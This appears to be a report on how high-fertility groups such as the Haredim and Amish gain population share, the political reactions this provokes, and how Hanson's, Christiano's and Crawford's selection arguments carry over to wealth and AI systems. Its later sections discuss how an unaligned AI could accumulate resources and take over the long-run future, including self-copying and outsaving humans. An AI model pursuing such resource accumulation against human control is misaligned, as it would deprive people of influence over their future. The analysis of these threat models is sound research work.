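The majority in Israel has already changed a rule that favoured large families. In 2001 the Knesset raised the monthly allowance for a family's fifth and each later child to more than 800 shekels, several times what a first child received. After the 2003 election, Likud formed a government with Shinui, a secular party that had campaigned against Haredi privileges. Netanyahu, as finance minister, cut the allowances. Children born from June 2003 received 144 shekels whatever their place in the family, and payments for children born earlier fell in stages.

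*Do Financial Incentives Affect Fertility?* (Cohen, Dehejia and Romanov, 2007) examined the effect of child allowances using records of all married Israeli women with at least two children from 1999 to 2005. The researchers compared women who stood to gain different amounts from another birth, before and after the allowance rules changed. The average allowance raised fertility by 7.8%, and the 2003 cut in allowances reduced it. The effect appeared even among Haredim, whose religious teaching discourages birth control.

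Couples might simply have delayed births until payments recovered. But the published version, *Financial Incentives and Fertility* (2013), also found an effect among older women, who had less time left to delay, which suggests that some families ended up smaller. A 7.8% effect on a Haredi rate of 7.2 children per woman would be about half a child, most of the 0.7 drop in the official statistics over the following years. This comparison is rough because Haredim had received larger allowances than average but may have responded less to each shekel.

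In 2015, when the Haredi parties were back in the coalition, the government partly reversed a later round of cuts but did not restore the large premium for fifth and later children. The episode shows that a majority can impose a severe cut but may achieve little by it, since Haredi fertility fell but Haredi women still had more than six children each.

### The Amish and political exemptions

The Amish have sought exemptions too, but usually without seeking office. Their most important dispute was over schooling, because many states required attendance until 16 and Amish parents objected to sending children to high school. In 1965, Iowa officials tried to bus Amish children to a public school, and photographs of the children fleeing into a cornfield embarrassed the state. Iowa soon allowed exemptions.

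Wisconsin fined three Amish fathers five dollars each for keeping their children out of school after eighth grade. Amish teaching discourages lawsuits, so a committee of sympathetic outsiders, led by a Lutheran pastor, organised the defence. In *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972) the US Supreme Court ruled for the fathers. It held that high school would expose Amish teenagers to values at odds with their religion, and that exempting them would do the state little harm because Amish communities were law-abiding and supported their own members. Justice William Douglas partly dissented because the court had not asked what most of the children wanted. He argued that the parents' choice might prevent a child who wanted to be a pianist or an astronaut from becoming one.

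Douglas's objection matters for retention as well as children's rights. Ending school at 14 makes leaving the Amish harder, so the ruling, which the Amish won without any voting strength, protected one of the conditions for their growth.

Other exemptions followed the same pattern. In 1965, Congress excused self-employed Amish people from Social Security taxes on condition that they gave up the benefits. When an Amish employer asked for the same treatment for his workers, the Supreme Court refused in *United States v. Lee* (1982), but Congress granted most of what he wanted six years later. These exemptions cost outsiders very little because the Amish are few and give up the benefits. The exemptions might not last if the Amish became a tenth of the population, especially if the country needed conscripts.

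Few Amish people vote. In *Bush Fever* (2007), Kraybill and Kopko estimated that about 13% of Amish adults in Lancaster County, Pennsylvania, voted in the 2004 presidential election, despite a Republican effort to register them. Amish influence per head on national politics is therefore well below average. Their numbers could double several times without much effect on who governs, unless their attitude to politics changed.

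### The East Ramapo school board

In East Ramapo, a school district about 30 miles north of New York City, a growing Haredi population gained control of the school board. By the 2010s the district's public schools had around 9,000 pupils, most of them Black or Latino, while more than 20,000 children in the district attended private schools, nearly all yeshivas. Orthodox and Hasidic voters had elected a majority of the nine-member board since 2005, and most of the people choosing the board did not use the public schools it ran.

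From 2009 the board cut hundreds of jobs, reduced full-day kindergarten and cut arts and sports. It also spent heavily on buses and special education for private-school pupils, and tried to sell a closed public school to a Jewish congregation for a price state officials judged too low. Henry Greenberg, a former federal prosecutor sent by the state to investigate, concluded in 2014 that the board appeared to favour private schools over public ones.

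The board's defenders had a reasonable case about money. New York's aid formula measured a district's wealth per public-school pupil, so a district with relatively few of them looked rich even though many of its families were poor. State law also required the district to provide buses and other services for private pupils. Yeshiva parents paid property taxes for schools they didn't use, and had the same right as anyone else to vote for lower taxes. Some residents also saw antisemitism in the criticism. But these arguments explain the tight budget better than the board's choice of which services to cut.

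The voting system made the board's control nearly complete. Every voter could vote for every seat, so a cohesive bloc with just over half the votes could win all nine. In Israel's proportional system, the same bloc would win just over half the seats. In 2020 a federal judge ruled that the district's system illegally diluted Black and Latino votes, and an appeals court agreed in 2021. The district argued that people were voting on school policy, not by race, but the courts held that the plaintiffs didn't need to prove a racial motive. The district switched to nine wards, which gave public-school families a better chance of winning some seats.

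The shift of control was peaceful and mostly legal, but the families who lost control were badly served for years. Three conditions favoured the high-fertility group: its members lived close together, turnout was low among everyone else, and the election was winner-take-all. Few national governments are elected under all three conditions.

### Northern Ireland, Lebanon and Quebec

The United Kingdom divided Ireland in 1921 along a border that left Protestants outnumbering Catholics by about two to one in Northern Ireland. Most Protestants wanted to stay in the United Kingdom, and most Catholics wanted a united Ireland. Catholics had more children, but for decades they also emigrated more, which kept their share of the population near a third. The gap later narrowed, and the 2021 census was the first in which Catholics outnumbered Protestants. In that census, 45.7% of people were Catholic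 or from a Catholic background, and 43.5% were from a Protestant or other Christian background.

Some political control followed the growth of Northern Ireland's Catholic population. In 2022 Sinn Féin, which wants a united Ireland, became the largest party in the regional assembly, and in 2024 its deputy leader, Michelle O'Neill, became first minister. But the 1998 peace agreement requires the two communities to share power, and the deputy first minister has the same powers as the first. Irish unity would need a majority in a referendum, and polls have generally found more support for staying in the United Kingdom. Many people from Catholic backgrounds, and a growing number of people from neither community, do not vote on religious lines.

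The Troubles killed about 3,500 people between the late 1960s and 1998, while Protestants were still clearly a majority. Catholics had been protesting against discrimination in housing, jobs and local voting. In the city of Derry, Protestant politicians drew the ward boundaries so that a mainly Catholic population elected a mainly Protestant council. Fear of Catholic numbers helped produce these rules, which in turn helped cause the conflict. By the time Catholics outnumbered Protestants, power-sharing had reduced what a majority could take, and there was no comparable violence.

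Lebanon's leaders have avoided holding a census since 1932, when the last one found a small Christian majority. Under an unwritten pact of 1943, the president is a Maronite Christian, the prime minister a Sunni Muslim and the speaker of parliament a Shia Muslim. Christians also received six seats in parliament for every five Muslim seats. Muslims later became a majority through higher birth rates and Christian emigration, but another census would have threatened the whole arrangement.

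Lebanon's civil war, from 1975 to 1990, killed perhaps 150,000 people. Muslims' demands for a larger share of power were one cause, but armed Palestinian groups, Syria and Israel all played large parts, so it would be wrong to treat the war as a result of birth rates. The settlement of 1989 gave Christians and Muslims equal numbers of seats in parliament and moved powers from the president to the cabinet. Outside estimates now put Muslims at around two-thirds of citizens. They have gained power since 1943, but only after a war, and much less than their share of the population would give them.

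French Canadians had a slogan for growth through births, "the revenge of the cradle". Britain conquered their colony in 1760, when it had about 70,000 French settlers, and very few more arrived from France. Heavy British immigration followed, and hundreds of thousands of French Canadians left for New England. Large Catholic families still kept French speakers at close to 30% of Canada's population for a century, but never gave them a national majority.

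Quebec's fertility then fell from about four children per woman in the late 1950s to below replacement around 1970, and to about 1.4 by the mid-1980s. In the same years many people stopped attending church, and the provincial government took over schools and hospitals that the church had run. The religious commitment that had supported large families weakened within the group, without an outside majority forcing the change.

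French speakers gained their greatest control in Quebec after this fall in births. They elected a separatist government in 1976, and a 1977 law made French the normal language of work and required most immigrants' children to attend French schools. In 1995 the province came within about one percentage point of voting for independence. The change was peaceful apart from bombings and kidnappings by a small separatist group, which killed a minister in 1970. Quebec's share of Canada's population fell from 29% in 1951 to 23% in 2021, so its influence now came from political organisation and a provincial majority rather than births.

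### When fear of numbers leads to coercion

In each of these places, people tried to protect their position before they were outnumbered. James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) explains why this can be tempting. A rising group may promise to treat its rivals well, but nothing forces it to keep that promise once it is stronger, so its rivals may prefer to fight while they still have the advantage. The argument works best for large, sudden shifts of power. A group that gains a few tenths of a percentage point a year gives its rivals no strong reason to start a war, but it may give them a reason to redraw districts, avoid a census or restrict births.

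Rebellion seems to depend more on exclusion from government than on numbers alone. In *Why Do Ethnic Groups Rebel?*, Cederman, Wimmer and Min (2010) examined ethnic groups worldwide from 1946 to 2005. Groups shut out of state power were more likely to rebel, particularly if they were large or had recently lost power. The finding fits Northern Ireland, where conflict began under exclusion and the population crossover came later, under power-sharing. It also suggests that the riskiest response to a growing minority is to take away its share of government.

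Serbia tried to keep control of Kosovo as the province's Albanian majority grew. Albanians rose from 67% of the population in 1961 to 77% in 1981, because they had many more children than Serbs and because Serbs were leaving. Serbian nationalists presented Albanian births as a threat. In 1989 Serbia ended most of Kosovo's self-government, and then dismissed many Albanians from public jobs. War followed in 1998, Serbian forces drove out hundreds of thousands of Albanians, and NATO intervened. Kosovo declared independence in 2008. The Albanian majority eventually gained control, but through a war and foreign intervention that Serbia's efforts to keep power had helped cause.

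Fear of a takeover can also lead to coercion where a takeover is unrealistic. Muslims were only about 4% of Myanmar's population in 2014, yet Buddhist monks campaigned against their birth rate. Local authorities had already imposed a two-child limit on the Rohingya, a Muslim minority, in parts of Rakhine state. A 2015 law let officials require women in selected areas to wait three years between births. In 2017, an army campaign drove more than 700,000 Rohingya into Bangladesh. Fear of births was only one cause of the campaign, which was also a response to attacks by Rohingya militants. But that fear had helped make the Rohingya seem dangerous long before then.

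Milder reactions are easier to measure. Craig and Richeson (2014), in *On the Precipice of a "Majority-Minority" America*, told some white Americans about projections that white people would become a minority. Those participants then expressed more conservative views than participants who hadn't read about the projections, even on issues unrelated to race. This suggests that publishing a forecast can itself provoke opposition to the growing group, though a short experiment can't establish how long the change lasts.

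Unlike the Albanians and the Rohingya, Israel's Haredim have votes, parties and regular access to government, and their opponents have so far responded through elections, courts and budgets. But because so few Haredim serve in the army, a future government led by them would depend for its defence on soldiers who were almost all from the rest of the population. The need to keep those soldiers willing to serve would limit what such a government could do, even with a secure majority in the Knesset.

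## Arguments from the demographic case to control of the long-term future

Some writers use the Amish and the Haredim to argue about the next several centuries. The economist Robin Hanson expects groups like them to inherit the world. Paul Christiano, later known for his AI alignment research, argued more broadly in 2013 that influence passes over time to whoever cares most about the distant future. He gave large families as one example, alongside investment and politics. Hanson's forecast depends on birth rates and retention staying high for centuries. Christiano's claim also depends on whether wealth and AI systems compound the way families do.

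### Hanson's forecast

On his blog, Overcoming Bias, Hanson sets out the argument most fully in *Bow To Our Future Overlords*. It has four steps:

1. World population will soon fall, because low fertility is part of a culture that almost every country now shares.
2. The economy will shrink with it. Fewer and older people will make fewer inventions, so innovation will slow even faster than the population falls.
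3. Groups that reject modern technology will then lose less by doing so, because the rest of the world will no longer be pulling ahead of them.
4. Insular groups with large families will keep growing until they make up most of the population.

In *Turn the Ship, or Abandon It*, he expects the decline to begin in about 40 years and last for several centuries. He thinks humanity would survive it. But in *Four Culture Fixes*, from May 2026, he lists democracy, gender equality, legal due process and open inquiry among the things that might disappear, at least for a while.

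The third step is Hanson's conclusion that innovation will nearly stop. It answers the objection that a sect that travels by buggy seems unlikely to displace neighbours who are richer and better armed, and whose lead grows every year. Hanson used to mock science fiction in which groups that resist innovation do well, but he changed his mind when he reached this conclusion.

Some of Hanson's supporting claims are weaker. He writes that the main change of the past half century is that fewer women become mothers, while mothers have about as many children as before. But in the rich countries that Geruso and Spears studied, most of the fall in completed fertility came from mothers having fewer children. Hanson also compares the insular groups to the early Christians, who he says outbred the rest of the Roman Empire. A reader commenting on *I don’t think the Amish are the future of America*, a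 blog post replying to Hanson, objects that the early Christians were known for winning converts. The Amish grow mainly through births.

Hanson presents the forecast as part of a theory that modern culture has stopped adapting to its environment. *Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument* also questions why he needs the theory if his complaint is simply that liberal societies have too few children. Births and retention are enough to forecast who will be the majority. But Hanson needs the theory for his further claim that replacing one civilisation with another only postpones the problem, because the new one would eventually drift too.

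### Small starting numbers

There are about 420,000 Amish and roughly 1.4 million Israeli Haredim, together 1.8 million people in a world of more than eight billion. If they doubled every 20 years for a century, they would number 58 million, or 0.7% of today's world population.

Hanson's timescale is "a few centuries", which simple arithmetic supports if the growth lasts. If the rest of the world stayed at 8.2 billion people, the two groups together would match it after about 12 doublings, or 240 years. If the rest of the world shrank by a fifth each generation, they would match it in about 200 years, with a little under two billion people on each side. Counting Haredim in other countries and similar sects might double the starting number, but would bring the date forward by only 20 years.

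The length of the forecast is a stronger objection than the Amish's small numbers, which matter less than they seem to. The Amish have doubled about six times since 1900, and the forecast requires ten more doublings in conditions that nobody can foresee. If their fertility fell to three children per woman, as might happen after a decline like the Hutterites', and 85% of children still stayed, the ten doublings would take about 540 years instead of 200.

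### Land and contact with outsiders

*I don’t think the Amish are the future of America* argues that no group can be both big and insular for long, and that fertility falls when a group stops being insular. The evidence from Mormons and Hispanic Catholics fits this. The Haredim are a partial counterexample, since they make up 13% or 14% of Israel's population, live mostly in cities and still have more than six children per woman. No insular group has yet become a majority in a modern country, so we don't know how one would behave.

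Size could make insularity easier in some ways, because a larger community can support more of its own shops and employers, giving its members less reason to deal with outsiders. But it also has to supply more of what outsiders used to provide. While the Amish are one in 800 Americans, they can sell furniture to the rest and rely on them for surgeons and soldiers. If they were half the population, they would have to train many of their own surgeons and soldiers or change what they expect from medicine and defence. Hanson acknowledges that such groups would find it hard to run and defend a whole economy. The training is the larger threat to retention, because the Amish avoid long schooling in order to keep their children in the community.

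Land is less of a barrier to Amish growth than people often assume. The United States has roughly 880 million acres of farmland. At 80 acres per family, that is enough for 11 million farms, or 55 million people in households of five. If each family needed only five acres for a pasture and a garden, the same land would hold far more people than the country has now. So a shortage of land could end farming as a normal Amish occupation, as it largely has in Holmes County, long before it stopped the population from growing. The objection then shifts from land to work. Another reader of the same blog post asks what the Amish will do once the market for their furniture is saturated, and suspects that people with ordinary jobs and schooling would be Amish in little more than name.

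Hanson's *Cultural Rationality* gives some support to this worry. He points out that people continue to absorb culture as adults from the firms, cities and clubs they join. That process could also help a successful sect, since much of the world copied the West when it was rich. So far it hasn't helped the Amish, who have gained very few converts.

The blog post also briefly attributes these groups' high fertility to keeping women at home and poorly educated. This doesn't fit the Haredim, most of whose women have jobs, or Saudi Arabia, where births fell anyway. The post's better argument, which resembles Collins and Page's, is that selection should eventually raise fertility among the majority too. Hanson relies on the same kind of selection, but disagrees with the post about whether the recovery will come soon enough and whether it can happen among people who live ordinary lives. If majority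 fertility did recover, the insular groups would gain population share more slowly.

### Technology

Hanson allows that the forecast fails if people develop human-level AI or end ageing before innovation stops. In *Turn the Ship, or Abandon It* he calls these "off chances", while *Four Culture Fixes* begins its forecast with "Unless we achieve human level AI soon".

This exception is the most serious problem for his forecast. His second step assumes that invention depends on the number of people available to do it. AI that could do research would let invention continue even if the population kept shrinking, and it wouldn't need to match people at everything. Without the pause in innovation, the third step fails too, and groups that reject technology again fall further behind their neighbours every year. They might still outnumber those neighbours, but population would then be a poor guide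 to power. Longer lives would also slow any takeover, because the majority would stop losing people to old age and its share would fall only as fast as new births diluted it.

### What Hanson proposes

Hanson's first proposal assumes that the forecast comes true. He suggests that people who want part of modern civilisation to survive should work out what an Amish-like society would value by its own standards and separate it from what that society would reject. He compares the future rulers to the medieval monks who chose which Roman manuscripts to copy. Economists, for example, could explain how a society can reach its goals, whatever they are, without building in the goals of recent societies, and could make the methods simple enough to try on a small scale. He warns against hiding liberal values inside useful knowledge, because he expects the new rulers to anticipate the trick and probably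 avoid it. It could also spoil other people's sincere efforts to help them.

He also asks the declining majority not to suppress insular groups while they are small. Forcing them to adopt majority customs could lower their fertility to the majority's level, and he fears nobody would then be left to reverse the decline.

*Four Culture Fixes* looks for ways to avoid the outcome:

- People could found new insular, fertile communities that keep more of modern culture. *Retrospective on Shall the Religious Inherit the Earth* describes an earlier version of this idea and presents it as a strategy for people concerned about the long-term future.
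- Governments could let profit-making firms into areas now closed to them, including government itself and paying parents to raise children.
- Groups could judge their leaders by market forecasts of how much influence the group will have in a century or two.
- A large group could adopt a distant goal that it treats as sacred, such as having a million people living in space, and reward leaders according to forecasts of when it will be reached.

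Only the first proposal has a historical precedent, and that precedent is discouraging. Hanson says that very few cults become both fertile and durable, and that the successful ones are likely to be religious. Founders who wanted to keep modern culture would also have to decide how much of it to let their children see, since separation from that culture is a large part of why Amish and Haredi children stay in their communities. The two forecasting proposals require a group to care about results that no current member will live to see, and a group that already cared that much would have less need of the markets.

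### Christiano's argument from patience

In *Why might the future be good?* (2013), Christiano starts from a similar observation about selection but reaches a much more hopeful conclusion. Over a long enough time, he writes, "What natural selection selects for is patience." Patient investors save more and end up with more of the wealth. People who care about the future may have more children to influence it. Those who care what government looks like in a hundred years will spend their political influence on that instead of on winning today.

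He had to explain why this hasn't already happened. One reason he gives is that animals, including people, rarely plan backwards from a distant outcome. Another is that values are hard to pass on. He calls children "very lossy copies" of their parents, and says foundations have the same problem, because each new employee pulls a foundation's aims back towards those of the hiring pool. Machine intelligence could change this if its makers could choose each new generation's values directly.

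Christiano then argued that the values left after removing short-term wants are mostly moral, and would be only modestly worse than his own by his own standards. So he expected a future shaped by patient people to be fairly good.

The Amish and the Haredim are poor evidence that patience helps a group gain long-term influence. Amish couples don't have six children in order to control society centuries from now, and most Amish adults don't vote. Their share of the population grows because of how they live, whatever they think about the distant future. The Quiverfull movement is a closer match, since some of its members did hope to gain influence through large families, but it seems to have stalled. Selection favours whatever produces more adherents who stay. Patience can do this, but a religious duty to marry young and avoid birth control has so far worked better.

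### Replicator dynamics and a third group

Crawford (2024), in *Should we expect the future to be good?*, tests Christiano's argument with a model from evolutionary game theory. Neil Crawford wrote it during a fellowship at the Center on Long-Term Risk, an organisation that studies how to prevent suffering on a very large scale. The model, known as replicator dynamics, tracks each group's share of a population:

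rate of change of a group's share = its share × (its propagation rate − the average propagation rate)

The propagation rate covers every way of gaining adherents, including births and persuasion. A group's share of the population grows when its rate is above average and shrinks when it is below. The average rises as fast-growing groups become more common, so a group's share can grow for a long time and then start to shrink even if its own rate stays the same.

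Crawford begins with a population in which longtermists, people who give great weight to the distant future, make up 1% and grow 10% faster per step than everyone else. Crawford says they reach 5% after 7 steps, but the correct figure is about 17. Going from 1% to 5% raises the ratio of longtermists to others from 1:99 to 1:19, a factor of 5.2, and 1.1 multiplied by itself 17 times is 5.1. After 7 steps they would be only 1.9% of the population. If a step is a decade, the wait is about 170 years instead of 70.

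In the more important example, Crawford adds a third group by dividing longtermists into those who roughly share Christiano's values and "fanatics", who care just as much about the future but want something he would find terrible, such as a society built on ethnic supremacy. In the table, the first group multiplies by 1.5 each generation and the fanatics by 1.8, while everyone else stays at the same number.

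| Generation | Longtermists with Christiano's values | Fanatics | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 0.2% | 98.8% |
| 4 | 4.8% | 2.0% | 93.2% |
| 8 | 17.5% | 15.0% | 67.5% |
| 12 | 28.2% | 50.3% | 21.5% |
| 16 | 20.6% | 76.3% | 3.1% |
| 20 | 11.5% | 88.2% | 0.3% |

For twelve generations, the people who share Christiano's values seem to be winning, but fanatics overtake them in the ninth. (Crawford's graph has the same shape but a lower peak, just over 20%. It treats 1.5 and 1.8 as continuous growth rates, under which the fanatics gain on the other longtermists by 35% per step instead of 20%.)

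These rates are invented, and Crawford admits that no fanatical group is likely to keep the higher one forever. In another of his examples, ten fanatical groups take turns growing very fast and shrink the rest of the time, while the longtermists grow steadily at a moderate rate. The longtermists win because no fanatical group keeps growing fast, even though one of them is always growing faster than the longtermists. Fast growth seldom lasts in real religious groups either, as with the Mormons.

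The propagation rate also doesn't show retention separately from births. If the fanatics' factor of 1.8 came from births alone, they would have to retain more than 83% of their children to outgrow the other longtermists, assuming the others lost nobody. That rate is high for most religions, though the Amish and the Haredim both reach it.

Crawford then drops the assumption that everyone has equal influence, and multiplies each group's size by its influence per head. Christiano's allies might have more influence because they reason well and cooperate, while fanatics might have more because they are willing to seize power and silence opponents. Crawford thinks nobody can say which effect is larger. But a fixed advantage in influence per head only delays the outcome. If each ally had five times a fanatic's influence, the fanatics would overtake the allies about nine generations later than in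 the table. To change the outcome, the allies would have to use their influence to alter the growth rates, or to fix the rules permanently before they were outnumbered.

Crawford also doubts that patient people act on their patience. Those who worry about the distant future may hesitate to act drastically because they know how badly it could go. People with short-term aims can change the future without meaning to, for instance by reshaping an institution for their own benefit. This is a fair point about single decisions, but it is less convincing against Christiano's claim about compounding, because a careless act happens once while a higher growth rate applies every year. The exception is an act that destroys what patient people have accumulated or prevents them from accumulating more.

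Crawford concludes that there is no principled way to put a probability on the future being good. The three-group example supports well the narrower point that, even if patient people always win, Christiano's conclusion depends on which patient people there are.

### A saver and a spender

We can test the patience argument on wealth, without the complications of family life. Suppose one owner has 99% of a society's wealth and another has 1%. Both earn 5% a year. The richer owner spends two percentage points of that return and reinvests the other three, while the poorer owner reinvests all of it.

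| Year | Small owner's share |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% |
| 50 | 2.6% |
| 100 | 6.5% |
| 150 | 15.3% |
| 200 | 32.1% |
| 240 | 50% |
| 300 | 76.4% |
| 400 | 95.7% |

By year 240 the large owner's fortune has grown more than a thousandfold, even after all its spending. The owner loses only relative position, which matters if it cares how the rest of the world's wealth is used or if wealth gives power over other people.

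Lowering the return from 5% to 3%, with the same two points of spending, would barely change when the shares become equal. This matters because Caballero (2026), in *Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"*, argues that AI shifts income towards owners who save a lot, and that their saving then lowers the interest rate. Lower returns slow the growth of both owners' wealth, but they stop the shift only if the saver also begins to spend.

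On the Dwarkesh Podcast in June 2026, the economists Phil Trammell and Alex Imas disagreed about how likely that is. Trammell said that if some people never tire of accumulating capital, they will save more than others and end up with most of the wealth. Imas replied that most people do tire of it. He said they get rich partly to be admired, and then spend their money on things like libraries. Trammell answered that a few people have always seemed to want endless accumulation, but that "dissipation shocks" stopped them, in which heirs squandered the fortune or a foundation spent it. On either view, the smooth curve in the table has rarely occurred in practice.

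### The strategy-stealing assumption

Christiano returned to unequal patience in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019). The assumption is that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to gain influence over the long-run future, a similarly sized group of humans could use a matching one and gain about as much. An unaligned AI is one whose goals differ from those of the people it is supposed to serve. Christiano uses "influence" to mean flexible influence, such as money or computing power, that its owner can later use for any purpose.

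The assumption would be reassuring if true, because people wouldn't have to prevent every unaligned AI system from existing. If people with aligned AI controlled 99% of the world's resources and unaligned AI controlled 1%, people could copy whatever worked for the unaligned AI and expect to keep roughly 99%.

Christiano presented the strategy-stealing assumption as a premise to examine, and he listed ways it could fail. People have to stay alive and sane, but an AI may not need to keep anyone alive or sane. Simple goals may be easier to coordinate around than human ones. A system whose goals don't depend on avoiding destruction could also gain by threatening it.

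Unequal saving is another possible failure. Christiano answers by counting only the resources that people devote to the long term. If an unaligned AI cares more about the future than people do, it gets a "one-time advantage", because people's long-term resources are a smaller share of the total than they first appeared. After that, the two sides grow equally fast. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI and decision theory, called this "too glib" in the comments. He argued that if people would care more about the long term after thinking it over, even a one-time loss could deprive them of much of the future's potential value.

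In the saving example, the advantage is one-time if the large owner is a population instead of a single person and some of its members also reinvest everything. The AI starts with 1%, and its share eventually settles at a level that depends on how much the human savers started with.

| Human savers' initial share of all wealth | AI's long-run share |
|---|---|
| 33% | 2.9% |
| 10% | 9.1% |
| 1% | 50% |
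| None | 100% |

Christiano is therefore right if a reasonable number of people are as patient as the AI. If everyone spends even a little more than it does, the AI's advantage never stops growing. Dai's worry applies in the middle rows. Humans keep a large share there, but it belongs to a small group selected by their saving habits, whose values might be no better than those of Crawford's fanatics.

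### Comparing families, fortunes and AI systems

The demographic case is a useful guide to these other processes only where the parts correspond.

| Religious group | Wealth | AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| Births | Reinvested returns | Earnings spent on more copies or more computing power |
| Children who stay | Heirs and trustees who keep the founder's aims | Later systems that keep the goals of earlier ones |
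| Farmland | Good investments | Chips and electricity |
| Cuts to child allowances | Taxes on wealth | Taxes on the income or assets of AI systems |

The first two matches for wealth come from Christiano's 2013 essay. He discusses investors, parents and foundations together and says machines could pass on values more exactly. Dwarkesh Patel, the podcast's host, extended the first match to AI by arguing that selection will favour firms and agents that grow. The matches for farmland and allowances are new.

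Births closely resemble reinvestment because both produce compound growth, and in both cases a group's share depends on the ratio of growth rates. But raising a large family takes up much of the parents' adult lives, while an owner who reinvests gives up only spending.

The demographic case and the saving example match least well on retention. The saving example assumes that the small owner's money never changes its purpose. Suppose that both fortunes pass to heirs every 30 years, and that some of the saver's heirs become spenders. In 30 years the saver's money multiplies by 4.3 and the spender's by 2.4, so the savers' share breaks even if heirs holding 56% of their money keep saving. If heirs holding 85% of it kept saving, about the Amish retention rate, the savers' long-run share would be about 66% instead of 100%. Trammell's dissipation shocks suggest that actual retention for great fortunes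 has often been below break-even.

The retention rate for AI systems could be almost anything. An exact copy of a program has the same goals as the original, so a system that spread by copying itself might lose nothing. But developers replace models with newly trained ones, whose goals depend on their training regardless of the old model's goals. An AI system could also gain resources from people, much as a religious group gains converts. Christiano told Dai he was particularly worried that people would hand their resources to an unaligned AI because it seemed like a good idea at the time. Because so little is known about these losses and gains, Amish retention is a poor guide to how an AI system's share would change.

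Limits on resources change the final outcome only if they affect one side more than the other. A shortage of electricity that slowed every AI system equally would only delay a takeover. In the same way, a rise in house prices does little to a religious group's share of the population if it lowers everyone's fertility by the same proportion. The Hutterites' land problem was different because each new colony needed a whole farm, an expense their neighbours didn't face. An AI system that depended on scarce chips might be in a similar position if it competed with owners whose wealth was in land or buildings.

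As with the Israeli allowance cuts, a majority can use taxation to slow a growing minority. A tax on all wealth at the same rate takes the same proportion from saver and spender, so its effect on the ratio between them depends on who receives the revenue. If a 1% annual tax on all wealth went entirely to the large owner in the example, and that owner still spent only two points, the small owner's share would stop rising at about half. A 2% tax would keep it from rising at all. Trammell made the related point on the podcast that how a government raises money is a separate question from how it hands the money out. Taxes whose revenue goes to the large owner work much like defection, because they move part of each period's growth to the other side.

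The comparison is least reliable on speed. To go from 1% to half, a group's ratio to everyone else has to double 6.6 times. At the recent Amish growth rate, in an otherwise constant population, that takes about 145 years. The saver in the example needs 240 years. Trammell imagined a future in which one robot could build a hundred in a year, so the number of robots would double every eight weeks. If only one side had such robots, its stock could go from 1% to half of the total in a year. He added that the price of robots might fall just as fast, so that side's share of wealth need not grow at the same speed. Israel's courts and parliament have argued over the draft exemption for nearly three decades while the Haredi share rose by a few points, so a shift that took one year could be over before people agreed that it was happening.

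### A strategy that anyone could copy

The link between high fertility and strategy-stealing is also new to this report, and it may be the most useful of these comparisons. The Amish and Haredi strategy isn't secret or restricted. The majority could hold its share of the population by marrying young and having six children per woman, but it doesn't, because most people don't want the life this requires.

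Hanson describes the same reluctance among elites. He thinks large enough payments to parents would raise fertility, and that governments could fund them with debt the additional children would later repay. But he expects elites to refuse once they see what they would lose, including gender equality, long schooling and late marriage.

Partial copying wouldn't help the majority much either. If a group has five children per woman and retains 85% of them, other women would need to average 4.25 children to stop the group from gaining share. An increase from 1.6 to 2.1, which most governments would consider a great success, would only slow the group's gains. In the saving example, halving the large owner's spending would delay equality from year 240 to year 480.

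The demographic case counts against concluding that people who could match a high-fertility group's strategy will do so and keep their share of influence. It doesn't refute the strategy-stealing assumption, which is about what people could do. Success under that assumption means having flexible influence, and most people want influence less than they want to live in a particular way.

It is harder to say how far this reluctance would carry over to AI. Someone with a capable, aligned AI could tell it to reinvest and then live much as before, which is a far smaller sacrifice than raising six children. People might also save more if they saw what was at stake. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025) models households that expect their wealth to determine how much AI labour they will control. Each household saves more to increase its share, but because they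 all do this, everyone spends less and no one's share grows. That would be an example of strategy-stealing, though each household would still be tempted to spend a little more and let its share fall.
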